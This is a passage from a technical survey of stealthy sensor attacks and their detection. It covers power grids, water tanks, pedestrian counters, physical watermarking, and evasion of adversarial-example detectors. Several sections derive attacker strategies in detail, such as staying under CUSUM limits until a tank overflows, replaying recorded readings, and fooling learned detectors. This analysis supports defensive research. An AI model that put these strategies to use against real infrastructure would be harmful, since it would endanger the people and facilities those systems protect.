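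The attacker has to know H and control every meter whose reading Hc would change. A false voltage angle at one bus mainly affects the meters near it, so the attacker may need far fewer than all the meters in the grid. But the line properties in H are usually not public, and an attacker who gets them slightly wrong will leave some residual.

### Alternating current

On a real grid, the readings depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of their angles, so the model becomes z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function instead of a table of numbers. Hoque and colleagues note that an attack designed for the linear model generally leaves a residual in this one. An attacker who knows h and the present state x can avoid this by choosing a false state x′ and adding h(x′) − h(x) to the readings.

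Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, explain the weakness geometrically, using the set 𝓗 of all noise-free readings that some state of the grid could produce. In the three-meter example, 𝓗 is the line of points (x, x, 2x). J is the squared distance from the actual readings to the nearest point of 𝓗, with each reading scaled by its noise. A forgery that moves the readings along 𝓗 does not change this distance, however far it moves them.

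Xiao and Weng turn this into a condition for escaping detection. If g(z) is what the attacker makes of the readings z, τ is the alarm threshold and α is the false-alarm rate, then the attack has to satisfy

P( min over ẑ in 𝓗 of ‖g(z) − ẑ‖² < τ ) ≥ 1 − α

The condition requires the altered readings to fall within the alarm distance of 𝓗 at least as often as genuine readings are supposed to. It doesn't depend on how the attacker found g, so keeping the grid's parameters secret makes a suitable g harder to find but doesn't remove the weakness.

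To see whether an outsider could find one, Xiao and Weng trained a neural network on past readings. They built in the general form of the alternating-current equations, but not the parameters of any particular grid. They tested it on six standard simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, taking 1,440 snapshots of each. The simulations used demand patterns from a Pittsburgh utility and included 2% meter noise. The tests used two detectors, the chi-squared test and a neural network that flags readings it cannot reproduce well.

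With α at 5%, about 95% of genuine readings should pass. At the standard attack size, 95.1% of forged readings passed the chi-squared test and 96.9% passed the neural network. When Xiao and Weng tripled the attack size, these rates fell only to 92.4% and 94.6%. The chi-squared test would therefore have raised alarms on 7.6% of the larger forgeries, compared with about 5% of genuine readings, a difference too small to be much use as a warning to an operator.

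In these experiments, the attacker controlled every meter. In another test, on the 14-bus grid, Xiao and Weng limited how many meters the attacker controlled. As that number decreased, the attack's success rate fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply below a critical number of meters. Cutting the training data from 1,440 snapshots to 144 also made the attack less successful. Defenders may not be able to change the geometry, but they can restrict access to meters and old records.

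Xiao and Weng write that better detector design alone cannot overcome the limit. This is true for any test that uses only the distance to 𝓗 and raises an alarm when it is large, but not for every use of the residuals, because some forgeries leave other traces.

### Forgeries that agree too well

Several research groups have trained neural networks on a grid's real readings to produce false ones. Liu and colleagues found a flaw in three of these learned attack generators. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to produce the average of the plausible readings, and averaging removes noise. Its false readings therefore fit the equations better than real readings do.

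The ordinary test ignores this because it raises an alarm only when J is too high. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold. They measured J on 1,200 genuine snapshots and flagged anything below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th. In the three-meter example, the equivalent limits would be about 0.05 and 7.38, so the forged readings 13, 13 and 26, whose J is exactly zero, would cause an alarm. However, the upper limit is higher than the original 5.99, so the test is slightly less sensitive to faulty meters.

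On simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses, the two-sided test detected between 89% and 99% of the forgeries, while the ordinary test detected at most 5%. Both had false-alarm rates of 4–5%. On the 118-bus grid, the median J was 354.7 for genuine readings and between 8 and 16 for the forgeries. When Liu and colleagues applied three standard outlier detectors to the same residuals, the detectors found almost nothing. Such detectors flag points far from the centre of the normal data, but these forgeries lie closer to the centre than genuine readings do.

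Detection was weaker when the meter noise did not follow a bell curve or was correlated between meters. In those tests, the detection rate for one of the attacks fell to between 70% and 88%. A classifier given 100 labelled forgeries recovered most of the loss, but with false-alarm rates of up to 9.8%. An operator would also need those examples before the attack.

The test depends on the attacker replacing the readings with clean synthetic ones. An attacker who adds (3, 3, 6) to the genuine readings 11, 9.5 and 20 keeps their noise, and J stays at an unremarkable 1.21. The generator that Xiao and Weng describe also adds a change to the genuine readings, so the two-sided test would probably miss its attacks too. Liu and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers, who could try to restore a normal amount of noise. Their test takes very little computation and seems worth adding, but its detection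 rates apply to attackers who did not expect it.

### Small changes with large effects

Some changes in the state of a grid barely affect any meter. An attacker can therefore shift the estimated state a long way using false readings that differ from the true ones by no more than ordinary noise. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, such an attack moved the estimated state by more than 5% while the residual stayed near 0.00005.

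Their detector, *null-space alignment*, learns from past readings which combinations of readings normally stay close to zero. For example, take three buses that identical lines connect in a triangle. Under the linear model, the flows satisfy

P₁₂ − P₁₃ + P₂₃ = 0

so flows of 4, 6 and 2 are consistent, and changing the 6 to a 7 would leave −1 instead of 0. The detector finds such combinations statistically, without knowing H, and raises an alarm when one of them moves too far from zero.

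Li and colleagues tested the detector on simulated grids of 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses. Its score rose clearly during the attack on all four grids, while a general-purpose outlier detector failed on all four. Two neural networks that learn from sequences did about as well as Li's detector on the smallest grid but raised false alarms on larger ones. Li's detector worked with noise up to about 0.01 on the normalised scale that grid engineers use, a level Li and colleagues consider typical of modern instruments. With noise above roughly 0.08, an attacker could shift the state by 5% unnoticed.

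Such a detector can't find an attack of the form Hc, as the algebra above shows. Li and colleagues reply that a real attacker has to learn H from noisy records and will get it slightly wrong, so some of the false change will show up in the combinations that should be near zero. This is a fair argument about outside attackers, but it doesn't apply to someone who has stolen the operator's own model.

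It also doesn't fully explain their results, because they built their test attack from H itself. The detector may have caught the attack because noisy records contain little information about rare changes in the grid's state. If so, the detector was partly testing whether the state was unusual, and an attacker who chose a more ordinary false state might get past it.

### How much a physical law narrows the attacker's choice

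Power grids have more readings than unknowns, but many other systems have far fewer, which makes it less obvious that a physical law can help. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, using six years of hourly data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Their street network had 9,842 segments, with each walking direction treated as a separate segment. Each counter covered both directions of its street, so the counters measured 116 segments, or 1.18% of the network.

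The law is that people who walk into a junction also have to walk out of it, except for those who enter or leave buildings, stations and car parks. With so few counters, an operator cannot test this on the readings directly. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate the flow on every segment and to correct its estimates each hour as new counts arrive. The detector's score is

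(gap between predicted and reported counts)² + λ × (violation of the law in the estimated flows)²

where the gap also takes account of how much each prediction normally varies. Setting λ to zero removes the law. The model includes an allowance for people who enter and leave buildings, but the researchers limited its size. Without a limit, the model could explain any false count by inventing a crowd that had gone into a shop.

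A *stealthy attack* is one that keeps a given detector's score below its alarm threshold. For each number of compromised counters, the researchers searched for the stealthy attack that would change the estimated flows most, first without the law and then with it. They define the *attack margin* as

M = 1 − (worst corruption with the law) / (worst corruption without it)

A margin of 0 means the law made no difference, and a margin of 1 would mean it left the attacker no room. The thresholds were set separately for the two detectors so that their false-alarm rates matched.

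With one compromised counter, the worst attack found misplaced 9.4% of the city's estimated pedestrian-hours without the law and 4.3% with it, a margin of 0.54. With five counters, the margin was 0.39. With 20, about a third of the total, the law reduced the misplaced share from 62.8% to roughly 51%, a margin of 0.19. An attacker with many counters can invent a flow of people that almost balances at every junction, just as an attacker with all three meters can report 13, 13 and 26.

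The law rules out at most 41% of the independent directions in which an attacker could shift the flows without disturbing the honest counters. That share is almost the same for one compromised counter as for 20, so it would not have predicted this decline. The remaining directions must become more useful to the attacker as they compromise more counters.

The benefit seems to come from the law itself. When the researchers replaced the street map with a network that linked nearby places regardless of the streets, the margin with five counters fell from 0.39 to 0.09. The replacement network detected simple attacks almost as well as the street map, so a good detection rate on simple attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand a careful one. Using the law raised the average error in predicted counts by only 1.5%.

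### Why the computed worst case is a lower bound

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the threshold. The search starts with an attack and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the corruption. It stops when small adjustments no longer help, but a very different attack might still do more damage. If a stealthy attack can misplace 4.3% of pedestrian-hours, the worst case is therefore at least 4.3%.

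The researchers call this a conservative estimate, but it isn't conservative for a defender, because it may understate the danger. The margin is even harder to interpret. It divides one lower bound by another, so a stronger attack could lower it, as the researchers expect, or raise it. If a better search found an attack that misplaced 6% with the law in force, the margin for one counter would fall from 0.54 to 0.36. If it instead found one that misplaced 12% without the law, the margin would rise to 0.64.

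The attacks may also not have been fully stealthy. With five compromised counters, the detector that used the law flagged the optimised attack after a median of 64 hours, while the version without the law usually missed it for the whole week of the test. A fully stealthy attack would never cause an alarm, so the search may have met its stealth condition only approximately.

The corruption figures compare the model's estimates with and without an attack, because nobody knows the true flow on the 98.8% of segments without counters. When the researchers hid ten counters from the model, it reconstructed their counts with 23% less error than a standard interpolation method, but it had no advantage more than four segments from a working counter. The study covers one city and simulated attacks. Every method tested mostly failed to detect, within a week, a bias that grew over thirty days, and this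 weakness affects comparisons over time as well as between sensors.

### Protected meters

If the attacker needs to control a consistent group of meters, the operator can protect some of them, for example with secure communication links and tamper-resistant hardware. In the three-meter example, protecting any one meter is enough to prevent a perfectly consistent forgery. If the attacker cannot change the third meter's true reading of 20, only x = 10 fits it exactly.

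A larger grid needs more protection. A perfectly stealthy attack on the linear model must use a change c that leaves every protected reading unchanged. In the triangle of buses, if only the flow P₁₂ is protected, an attacker can still raise P₁₃ and P₂₃ by 1 each, because the three flows remain consistent. Protecting P₁₃ as well prevents this. In general, the operator can exclude every such attack only by protecting enough meters to determine the whole state without the others, which takes at least n meters. The grids simulated by Liu and colleagues would therefore need at least 27 of 68 meters protected in one case and 235 of 591 in the other, about 40% in both.

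Protecting fewer meters may still be worthwhile. Xiao and Weng's attack failed more often once it had too few meters to work with, although a better attack might need fewer. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that where counters are placed is a security decision, but they did not test different placements.

### Moving-target defence

An operator can also change the relations between readings. In *moving-target defence*, the operator periodically switches power lines in or out of service, or adjusts their electrical properties, so that an attacker's copy of H goes out of date.

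Suppose that bus 1 in the triangle supplies 10 units of power, of which bus 2 uses 2 and bus 3 uses 8. The flows P₁₂, P₁₃ and P₂₃ are 4, 6 and 2. The operator then halves the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2, which makes it easier for power to take that route. The flows become 4.8, 5.2 and 2.8, and they now satisfy

0.5P₁₂ − P₁₃ + P₂₃ = 0

An attacker who still relies on the old relation might add 1 to both P₁₂ and P₁₃. This would have passed before, but the check now gives −0.5 instead of 0, which the operator can detect if the meters are accurate enough. Adding 1 to both P₁₃ and P₂₃ would still pass, because neither flow is on the altered line. The operator therefore has to alter enough lines in the right places.

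The defence also forces an operator who had already chosen the cheapest safe flows to depart from them, and it requires equipment that can make the changes. In the example, supply and demand are the same as before, but the line between buses 1 and 2 now carries 20% more power. Liu and colleagues cite the need for extra infrastructure or changes to the grid as a reason to prefer tests that use existing readings. Some systems cannot use the defence at all. For example, a city cannot keep changing its street layout to protect its pedestrian counters.

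Frequent changes to the grid should make learned attacks harder, because the attacker has less time to collect records of the current grid. But they also affect the defender's learned detectors. Li and colleagues note that a change in the lines or line reactance alters the relations their method relies on, so the detector has to relearn them. Until then, the operator may have to choose between more false alarms and a less sensitive detector.

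## Checking values against their own past

When a tank has only one gauge, the control software can still check a suspicious reading against the reading from a minute earlier and the commands it has sent to the pump since. Such tests can catch false readings that look ordinary individually. They work best against sudden changes, so attackers have good reason to change readings gradually.

### Rate limits and one-step predictions

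The simplest of these tests limits how fast a reading may change. Suppose the gauge reports once a minute. The level rises by 1 cm a minute while the pump runs, and the pipes are too narrow for it to change by more than 3 cm a minute. A report that drops from 9 metres to 5 in one minute is then an obvious forgery. But an attacker who starts when the level really is 5 metres can keep reporting 5 while the tank fills, and the test will miss it because the reported level never changes.

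A stricter test predicts each reading. For a water tank, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, use the balance between inflow and outflow:

h(t+1) = h(t) + (Q_in − Q_out) / A

Here h is the level, A is the area of the tank's base, and Q_in and Q_out are the volumes of water that enter and leave during one step. If the reported level stays at 5 metres while the pump runs, the prediction is always 5.01 metres and the residual r(t) always has a magnitude of 1 cm.

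Whether 1 cm is enough to trigger an alarm depends on the noise. If genuine residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 cm, an alarm threshold of 1.5 cm would cause about one false alarm every four days, which most operators could tolerate. The frozen report's residual stays under that threshold every minute until the tank overflows.

### Adding up small deviations

The frozen report is suspicious because the residual is 1 cm every time. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is a running score that picks up this kind of persistence:

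S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

The score starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The engineer sets the allowance b somewhat above the average size of a genuine residual, which is 0.32 cm here, so that the score normally stays near zero. The table compares the two tests with b = 0.5 cm and τ = 5 cm, leaving out the noise.

| Residuals | One-step test, threshold 1.5 cm | CUSUM |
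|---|---|---|
| 4 cm once, then none | alarm at once | no alarm; S reaches 3.5 and falls |
| 1 cm every minute | no alarm | alarm in minute 11 |
| 0.5 cm every minute | no alarm | no alarm |

Urbina and colleagues found that most earlier research had tested each residual separately. They compared this method with the CUSUM in a room-sized experimental water treatment plant, where a pump doses the water with acid. Both tests caught a faked high pH reading that kept the pump running, but only the CUSUM caught a hijacked pump that ignored orders to stop while reporting that it had stopped.

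### How much an attacker can accumulate

The last row of the table shows the weakness of CUSUM, and the formula gives its size. Since S(t) is at least S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b, each residual satisfies

|r(t)| ≤ b + S(t) − S(t−1)

When these inequalities are added over n steps, every S cancels except the last and the first. The first is zero, and the last is at most τ if there has been no alarm, so

Σ |r(t)| ≤ nb + τ

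Over an eight-hour shift of 480 one-minute steps, the CUSUM test limits the total residual to 480 × 0.5 + 5 = 245 cm. The one-step test alone would allow 480 × 1.5 = 720 cm. Urbina and colleagues derive the attacker's best strategy, which reaches the CUSUM limit exactly. The attacker uses up the threshold at once with a residual of 5.5 cm, then continues at 0.5 cm a minute. Adding the one-step test would rule out the opening jump, but the attacker could use 1.5 cm a minute for the first five minutes, then 0.5 cm a minute, and still total 245 cm.

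These residuals add up to a false level because the predictor restarts each time from the last reported value, so each prediction already contains all the earlier falsification. If the predictor estimates each step's change accurately, the gap between the reported and true levels is the sum of all the residuals.

The attacker can make the tank overflow with a gap between the true and reported levels much smaller than 245 cm. Suppose the true level is 9 metres, the controller stops the pump when the reported level reaches 9.5 metres, and the tank overflows at 10 metres. The attacker lowers each report by 1.5 cm relative to the prediction for five minutes, then by 0.5 cm. After 100 minutes, the true level is 10 metres but the reported level is 9.45 metres, so the pump is still running. The rate limit, the one-step test and the CUSUM have not raised an alarm. The engineer cannot fix this by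 halving b to 0.25 cm, because that is less than the average genuine residual and the CUSUM score would climb even without an attack.

Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, simulate a similar attack on the level gauge of a chemical reactor. A slowly growing bias makes the reactor overflow 34 hours after the attack begins, and a chi-squared detector raises no alarm before the level passes its safety limit. Their software calculates whether a stealthy attack could take the process from its present state to an unsafe one, and how close the process is to that point, instead of trying to detect the attack directly. It then warns the operators, who can collect evidence or take precautions. These warnings are not evidence of an attack, so operators may come to ignore them if the plant often runs near its limits.

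### A predictor that runs without the gauge

An engineer could instead start the predictor from one trusted reading and then update it using only the flows in and out, not the reported level. The residual is then the whole gap between the reported and predicted levels, not just the part added in the last minute. With the same b and τ, the attacker could not shift the reported level more than 5.5 cm from the prediction without causing an alarm, and any lasting shift above 0.5 cm would eventually cause one. These limits hold however long the attack lasts, provided the attacker cannot also falsify the flows.

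But the predictor's own errors now accumulate. If it overestimates the rise by 1%, or 0.01 cm a minute, its error passes 0.5 cm after 50 minutes of filling, and the CUSUM raises a false alarm after 82 minutes. The operator then has to accept wider limits or regularly reset the predictor from a measurement that the attacker cannot alter, such as a dipstick reading.

Many detectors use a compromise called a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate by part of each residual. If the filter at the tank moved a tenth of the way towards each report, the attacker could move its estimate by 24.5 cm in a shift instead of 245 cm. The residual from the 1% error would settle at a harmless 0.1 cm. However, the residual from an unmetered leak of 0.1 cm a minute would settle at 1 cm and set off the alarm, even though nobody had tampered with the gauge.

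### No alarms, or the usual number

Hashemi and colleagues compare two ways of evading a chi-squared test that runs at every step. A *zero-alarm attack* never lets the score exceed the threshold. This limits the attacker, and an operator might notice that the usual false alarms have stopped. For example, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate that tests once a minute should raise about three alarms an hour. Against this detector, a *hidden attack* exceeds the threshold in 5% of steps, so the alarms continue at their usual rate.

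In those steps, the attacker can make the false reading as large as they like, so Hashemi and colleagues find no limit on how far a hidden attack can push the process. A zero-alarm attack can push it only a limited distance if the process settles by itself, like a hot oven cooling to room temperature. If the process is unstable without its controller, even a zero-alarm attack may push it arbitrarily far.

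Hashemi and colleagues simulated a stable process with two sensors. In the hidden attacks, the scores in the alarm steps were 1.5, 2, 10 or 100 times the threshold, and only the attacks at 10 and 100 times clearly enlarged the range of states the attacker could reach. An operator who looked at the size of each alarm would probably notice scores that high, and a second, much higher threshold could detect them automatically. Hashemi and colleagues call for combinations of detectors but do not test any.

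The 245 cm limit has the same gap, because it applies only while there are no alarms. Urbina and colleagues reset the CUSUM to zero after each alarm. If the operator dismisses one alarm as false, an attacker could add any amount in that step and then start again with a score of zero.

### Judging a detector by the damage it permits

Urbina and colleagues compare detectors against stealthy attacks by measuring how far an undetected attacker can push a chosen quantity per unit of time, and plotting this against the average time between false alarms. They don't use detection rates because the rate for stealthy attacks is zero by definition. The attacker adapts to every threshold the defender tries. One detector is better than another if it permits less damage for the same frequency of false alarms.

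In the experimental plant, water with a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes, and no detection model prevented this indefinitely. The attacker could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes when the detector used a simple linear model of the process, but needed more than five minutes when it used the most detailed nonlinear model.

The researchers also attacked a tank there. Its controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to make the reported level 0.3 metres too low. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the one-step test prevented overflows only when its thresholds were so low that it often raised false alarms. The CUSUM prevented overflows with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms.

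This second result is weaker than it looks. The attack-free trial lasted eight hours, so the 170-minute figure rests on about three false alarms. The allowance b was 0.002, presumably in metres, per one-second step, so an attacker could have gained 30 cm in 150 seconds if the predictor had restarted from every report. Either the predictor relied less on the reports than that, or the 20 attacks were not the worst possible.

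The CUSUM also did better on traffic recorded at a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. This traffic gave more realistic false alarms, but live attacks could not be tested there. Predicting a signal from both its own past values and a second signal that normally moves with it reduced the possible damage further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues found that the choice of controller also affects how much harm an attack does. When the attacker hijacked the equipment that adjusts the frequency, a controller that responded only to present error left a lasting deviation. One that also responded to accumulated error eventually removed the deviation, though it could still be large before then. Neither controller reduced the lasting harm from false sensor readings.

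*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests that a defender change the detection threshold at random from one period to the next, so that some periods have few false alarms and others let only small manipulations go undetected. An attacker who wants to be sure of avoiding an alarm then has to stay under the lowest threshold the defender might be using.

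### Replaying genuine readings

All these limits come from the residuals the attacker has to create. In a *replay attack*, the attacker records genuine readings during normal operation and later sends them in place of the live ones. Suppose the tank has a variable-speed pump, and the attacker records an hour when the pump ran at half speed and the level stayed near 5 metres. The next night, the attacker replays that hour to the controller while secretly running the pump at full speed. The controller keeps ordering half speed, so the predictor forecasts a steady level, which matches the recording. The recorded noise is also genuine, so the residuals stay normal however high the water gets.

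To do this, the attacker must control both the pump and the gauge, but does not need a model of the tank. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residuals at zero while driving the process into any state.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing their rotation speed while operators' screens showed normal readings. According to Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, Stuxnet led researchers to study replay attacks in particular. They note that recordings of a system in a steady state are statistically correct, so replaying them can get past traditional detectors.

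### A secret signal in the commands

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defense against replayed readings, now known as *physical watermarking*. The controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks that the readings respond to it. This can expose a recording, which contains the response to an old signal.

The tank's controller could vary the pump speed so that the level changes by an extra random amount each minute, with a standard deviation of 0.6 cm. The predictor's calculation includes this amount, so residuals from genuine readings still average 0.32 cm. During a replay, each residual contains the noise, the random amount from the recording and the current random amount. Their variances add up to 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.88, so the average residual is about 0.75 cm. The CUSUM score therefore climbs by about 0.25 cm a minute, and the alarm should sound after about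 20 minutes.

That watermark is large compared with a normal rise of 1 cm a minute, and it makes the pump work unevenly all day, even when there is no attack. But halving it to 0.3 cm would reduce the average residual during a replay to 0.47 cm, which is less than b, so the score would no longer climb steadily.

Much of the later research looks for a better compromise. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) give a method for linear systems whose properties the defender does not know in advance. The method learns these properties during operation, and they prove that the watermark converges to the best one. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermark design to nonlinear systems without changing the existing controller or detector.

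### Recent tests on machines

*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength of the watermark during operation. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to keep the watermark weak in normal use and strengthen it when the detector's output suggests an attack. The paper compares different rewards on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller. With a balanced reward, the detector's alarm was active for 69% of the time after a replay began. Rewarding detection alone raised this to 99.8%, but the watermark then used about 130 times as much energy in normal operation and disturbed the machine about 100 times as much. Rewarding only low energy use reduced the alarm's active time to 5%.

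They also tested the method on a real stepper motor, of the kind found in 3D printers. When the attacker replayed old positions and reversed the control signal, the detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples. On a digital copy of the same motor, the 2019 method for unknown linear systems converged on watermarks too weak to cause more than a few alarms. But the motor's behaviour changes with speed and direction, which violates that method's main assumption, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the method works on the systems it was designed for.

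*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated robot arm guided by a camera. The arm reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm, and the attacker replaces the live video with a recording. A neural network reduces each image to 64 numbers and predicts how they should change over the next four frames, given the watermarked commands. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other run, it had raised an alarm before the attack started.

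The detector also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 runs without an attack. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 8% to 39%, and even 8% would be a nuisance in a factory. Parameshwaran and colleagues hope that better predictions will reduce false alarms.

Without a watermark, the detector caught none of the 30 replays, but this is weak evidence that the watermark was necessary. The detector compares how well a replay and normal operation would each explain the residuals, and its formula distinguishes the two only by the extra spread that mismatched watermarks cause. Without a watermark, the formula treats both cases identically, so the detector could not have raised an alarm whatever the video contained. A different detector might have caught some of the replays.

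### Where watermarks do not help

A watermark has to stay secret, because an attacker who can read the commands sent to the pump could calculate the response and add it to the recording. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot observe the signal.

Watermarks also don't detect the slow drift described earlier. An attacker who subtracts a growing offset from the live readings preserves the response to the watermark, because the underlying readings are still genuine. An operator worried about both attacks would need a watermark and a CUSUM, but the attacker could still add 0.5 cm a minute undetected.

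Some defenders control no input to which they could add a secret signal as a watermark. A city doesn't control its pedestrians, and a lender doesn't control its applicants. In other systems, the controls are too coarse. The valves and pumps at the experimental plant's tank are either on or off, and Urbina and colleagues avoided switching the pumps rapidly in their attacks because it would have damaged the pumps. A watermark that relied on rapid switching would do the same damage. Azzam and colleagues add that the loss of control performance may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems, which are often the ones where an undetected replay would do the most harm.

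## Detectors that learn what normal inputs look like

A lender cannot use a watermark, but it can train software on the records of thousands of past applicants to flag new applications that look different. Such detectors often catch attackers who do not know about them, but researchers with full knowledge of how they work have usually evaded them.

### The scores they compute

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on genuine inputs, it rebuilds similar inputs well and unusual ones badly. The detector's score is the *reconstruction error*

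s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

where f compresses and g rebuilds. Take the three meters that should read x, x and 2x. A simple autoencoder that can keep only one number would learn this relation from past readings, without anyone writing it down. It would rebuild the forged readings 13, 10 and 20 as 10.5, 10.5 and 21, with an error of 7.5, which is the same as the J from the equations. It would also rebuild 13, 13 and 26 perfectly, so it would miss the same consistent forgery.

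Other detectors use the model's own workings. A neural network turns its input into a series of lists of numbers, called *features*, before it gives an answer. Feinman and colleagues proposed comparing an input's last list of features, φ(x), with the features of the n training inputs s that have the same label:

K(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

This is a *density* score, and σ sets how close a training input must be to count. Suppose each input has one feature, σ is 1, and the three genuine training inputs have the values 0, 1 and 2. A new input with the value 1 scores 0.58 and one with the value 4 scores 0.006, so the detector flags the 4.

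Xu and colleagues introduced *feature squeezing*, in which the detector simplifies the input, for example by reducing the number of colours in an image. It then runs the model on both versions and adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities to get a score. An attacker's changes are often finely tuned, so a little rounding can undo them. A lender, for instance, could round incomes to the nearest 5,000. If the model gives a crafted application with an income of 46,900 a 55% chance of repayment, but only 30% after rounding to 45,000, the probabilities of repayment and default each change by 0.25, so the score is 0.5. An honest application should score close to zero.

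A related method, also from Feinman and colleagues, keeps the input unchanged and randomly switches off parts of the network, which is called *dropout*. The score is the variance of the answers over many runs. If there are two possible answers and two runs give one of them 90% and 70%, the score is 0.02.

A *second classifier* is a network that the defender trains to distinguish genuine inputs from adversarial ones generated for the purpose. Its score is the probability that an input is adversarial. It can be very accurate on attacks like those in its training data, but its training provides no direct information about other attacks.

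### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on two standard sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. None of the detectors used autoencoders or feature squeezing, but one blurred each image before classifying it, which works on a similar principle.

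The tests covered attackers with three levels of knowledge. An unaware attacker targets only the model. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. A fully informed attacker knows everything, including the parameters.

All three used a strong attack that searches for an altered image x′ by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the change small, ℓ falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer the attacker wants, and c balances the two. To evade a density detector, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty that is zero once x′ has a higher density than half of the training images. The attacker then searches for an image that gets the intended wrong answer from the model and also passes the detector.

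The table gives their main results. Its last column compares the average change the informed attacker had to make with the change needed without a detector.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier, built into the model | digits: 98.5% detected; photographs: 70% detected with 40% false alarms | digits: always succeeded, with a 10% larger change |
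| Second classifier that uses inner features | photographs: 81% detected with 28% false alarms | photographs: evaded it, with a 34% larger change |
| Density | digits: detected; photographs: ineffective | digits: evaded it, with an 86% larger change |
| Dropout | digits: 75% detected; photographs: 95% detected | succeeded 98% of the time, with an 80% larger change on digits and about five times the change on photographs |
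| Blurring | digits: 80% of attacks stopped working | no larger change |

Several of these detectors failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. The classifier that uses inner features caught 99% of simpler attacks, which take one or a few crude steps, but only 81% of stronger ones, so testing on weak attacks can overstate how well a detector works. On photographs, the density score was higher for the altered image than for the original in 80% of cases, so a detector that flags low densities could not reliably identify the altered images.

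Another detector used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most and least. Adversarial digits showed unusual variation in directions where genuine digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the images, which are almost always black in MNIST but which the attacks had lightened slightly. An attacker could avoid this difference by leaving the borders unchanged. The method found no difference between genuine and adversarial photographs, which have no such borders.

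The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. Carlini and Wagner's first fully informed attack failed, with the detector catching 60% of the altered images. It failed because the way they had written the attacker's goal gave the search poor directions, so stopping there would have made the defence look fairly robust. When they instead looked for images that fooled many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, although people still could not see the changes to the photographs.

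Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. When the attacker trained a copy of the built-in second classifier on different images, 98% of the attacks on the copy also fooled the original. The attack succeeded just as often against a model without a detector, where the change it needed was only 4% smaller. The attacker needed no more than 5% of the training images to evade the density detector.

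### Why later defences also failed

These results led many researchers to test their own defences against adaptive attackers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, with full knowledge of each, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed figure. Some were detectors, and others tried to classify adversarial inputs correctly. The researchers who built twelve of the defences accepted the results, and those who built the other did not reply.

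The earlier tests were too weak, often because the testers reused an attack that had beaten some other defence. Some testers also gave the attacker a goal that Tramèr and colleagues call inconsistent, meaning that a higher score doesn't imply a better attack, so even a perfect search can fail. Their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and often targeted only one or two parts of a complicated defence. They conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

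One of their methods works against many detectors. To make the model report a particular wrong class, the attacker picks a genuine input from that class and alters the malicious input until its inner features match. In the density example, if the genuine input has a feature value of 1, the attacker aims for 1 as well. The detector and the later layers of the model both depend on these features, so the altered input gets the same score as the genuine one, 0.58, and the same answer from the model.

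This discouraging history concerns images, where the attacker can change every pixel. An applicant who controls only a few fields may be unable to match the features of a chosen genuine record. Tramèr and colleagues also claim only that the techniques' builders had not yet shown that they worked, not that the techniques are worthless.

### Hiding an attack without knowing the plant

The image attacks require a lot of calculation, but industrial detectors have failed against much cruder methods. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four published detectors that learn a plant's normal behaviour from recorded data. They used a *concealment attack*, in which the attacker has already disturbed the process and hides this by falsifying readings on the way from the controller to the detector.

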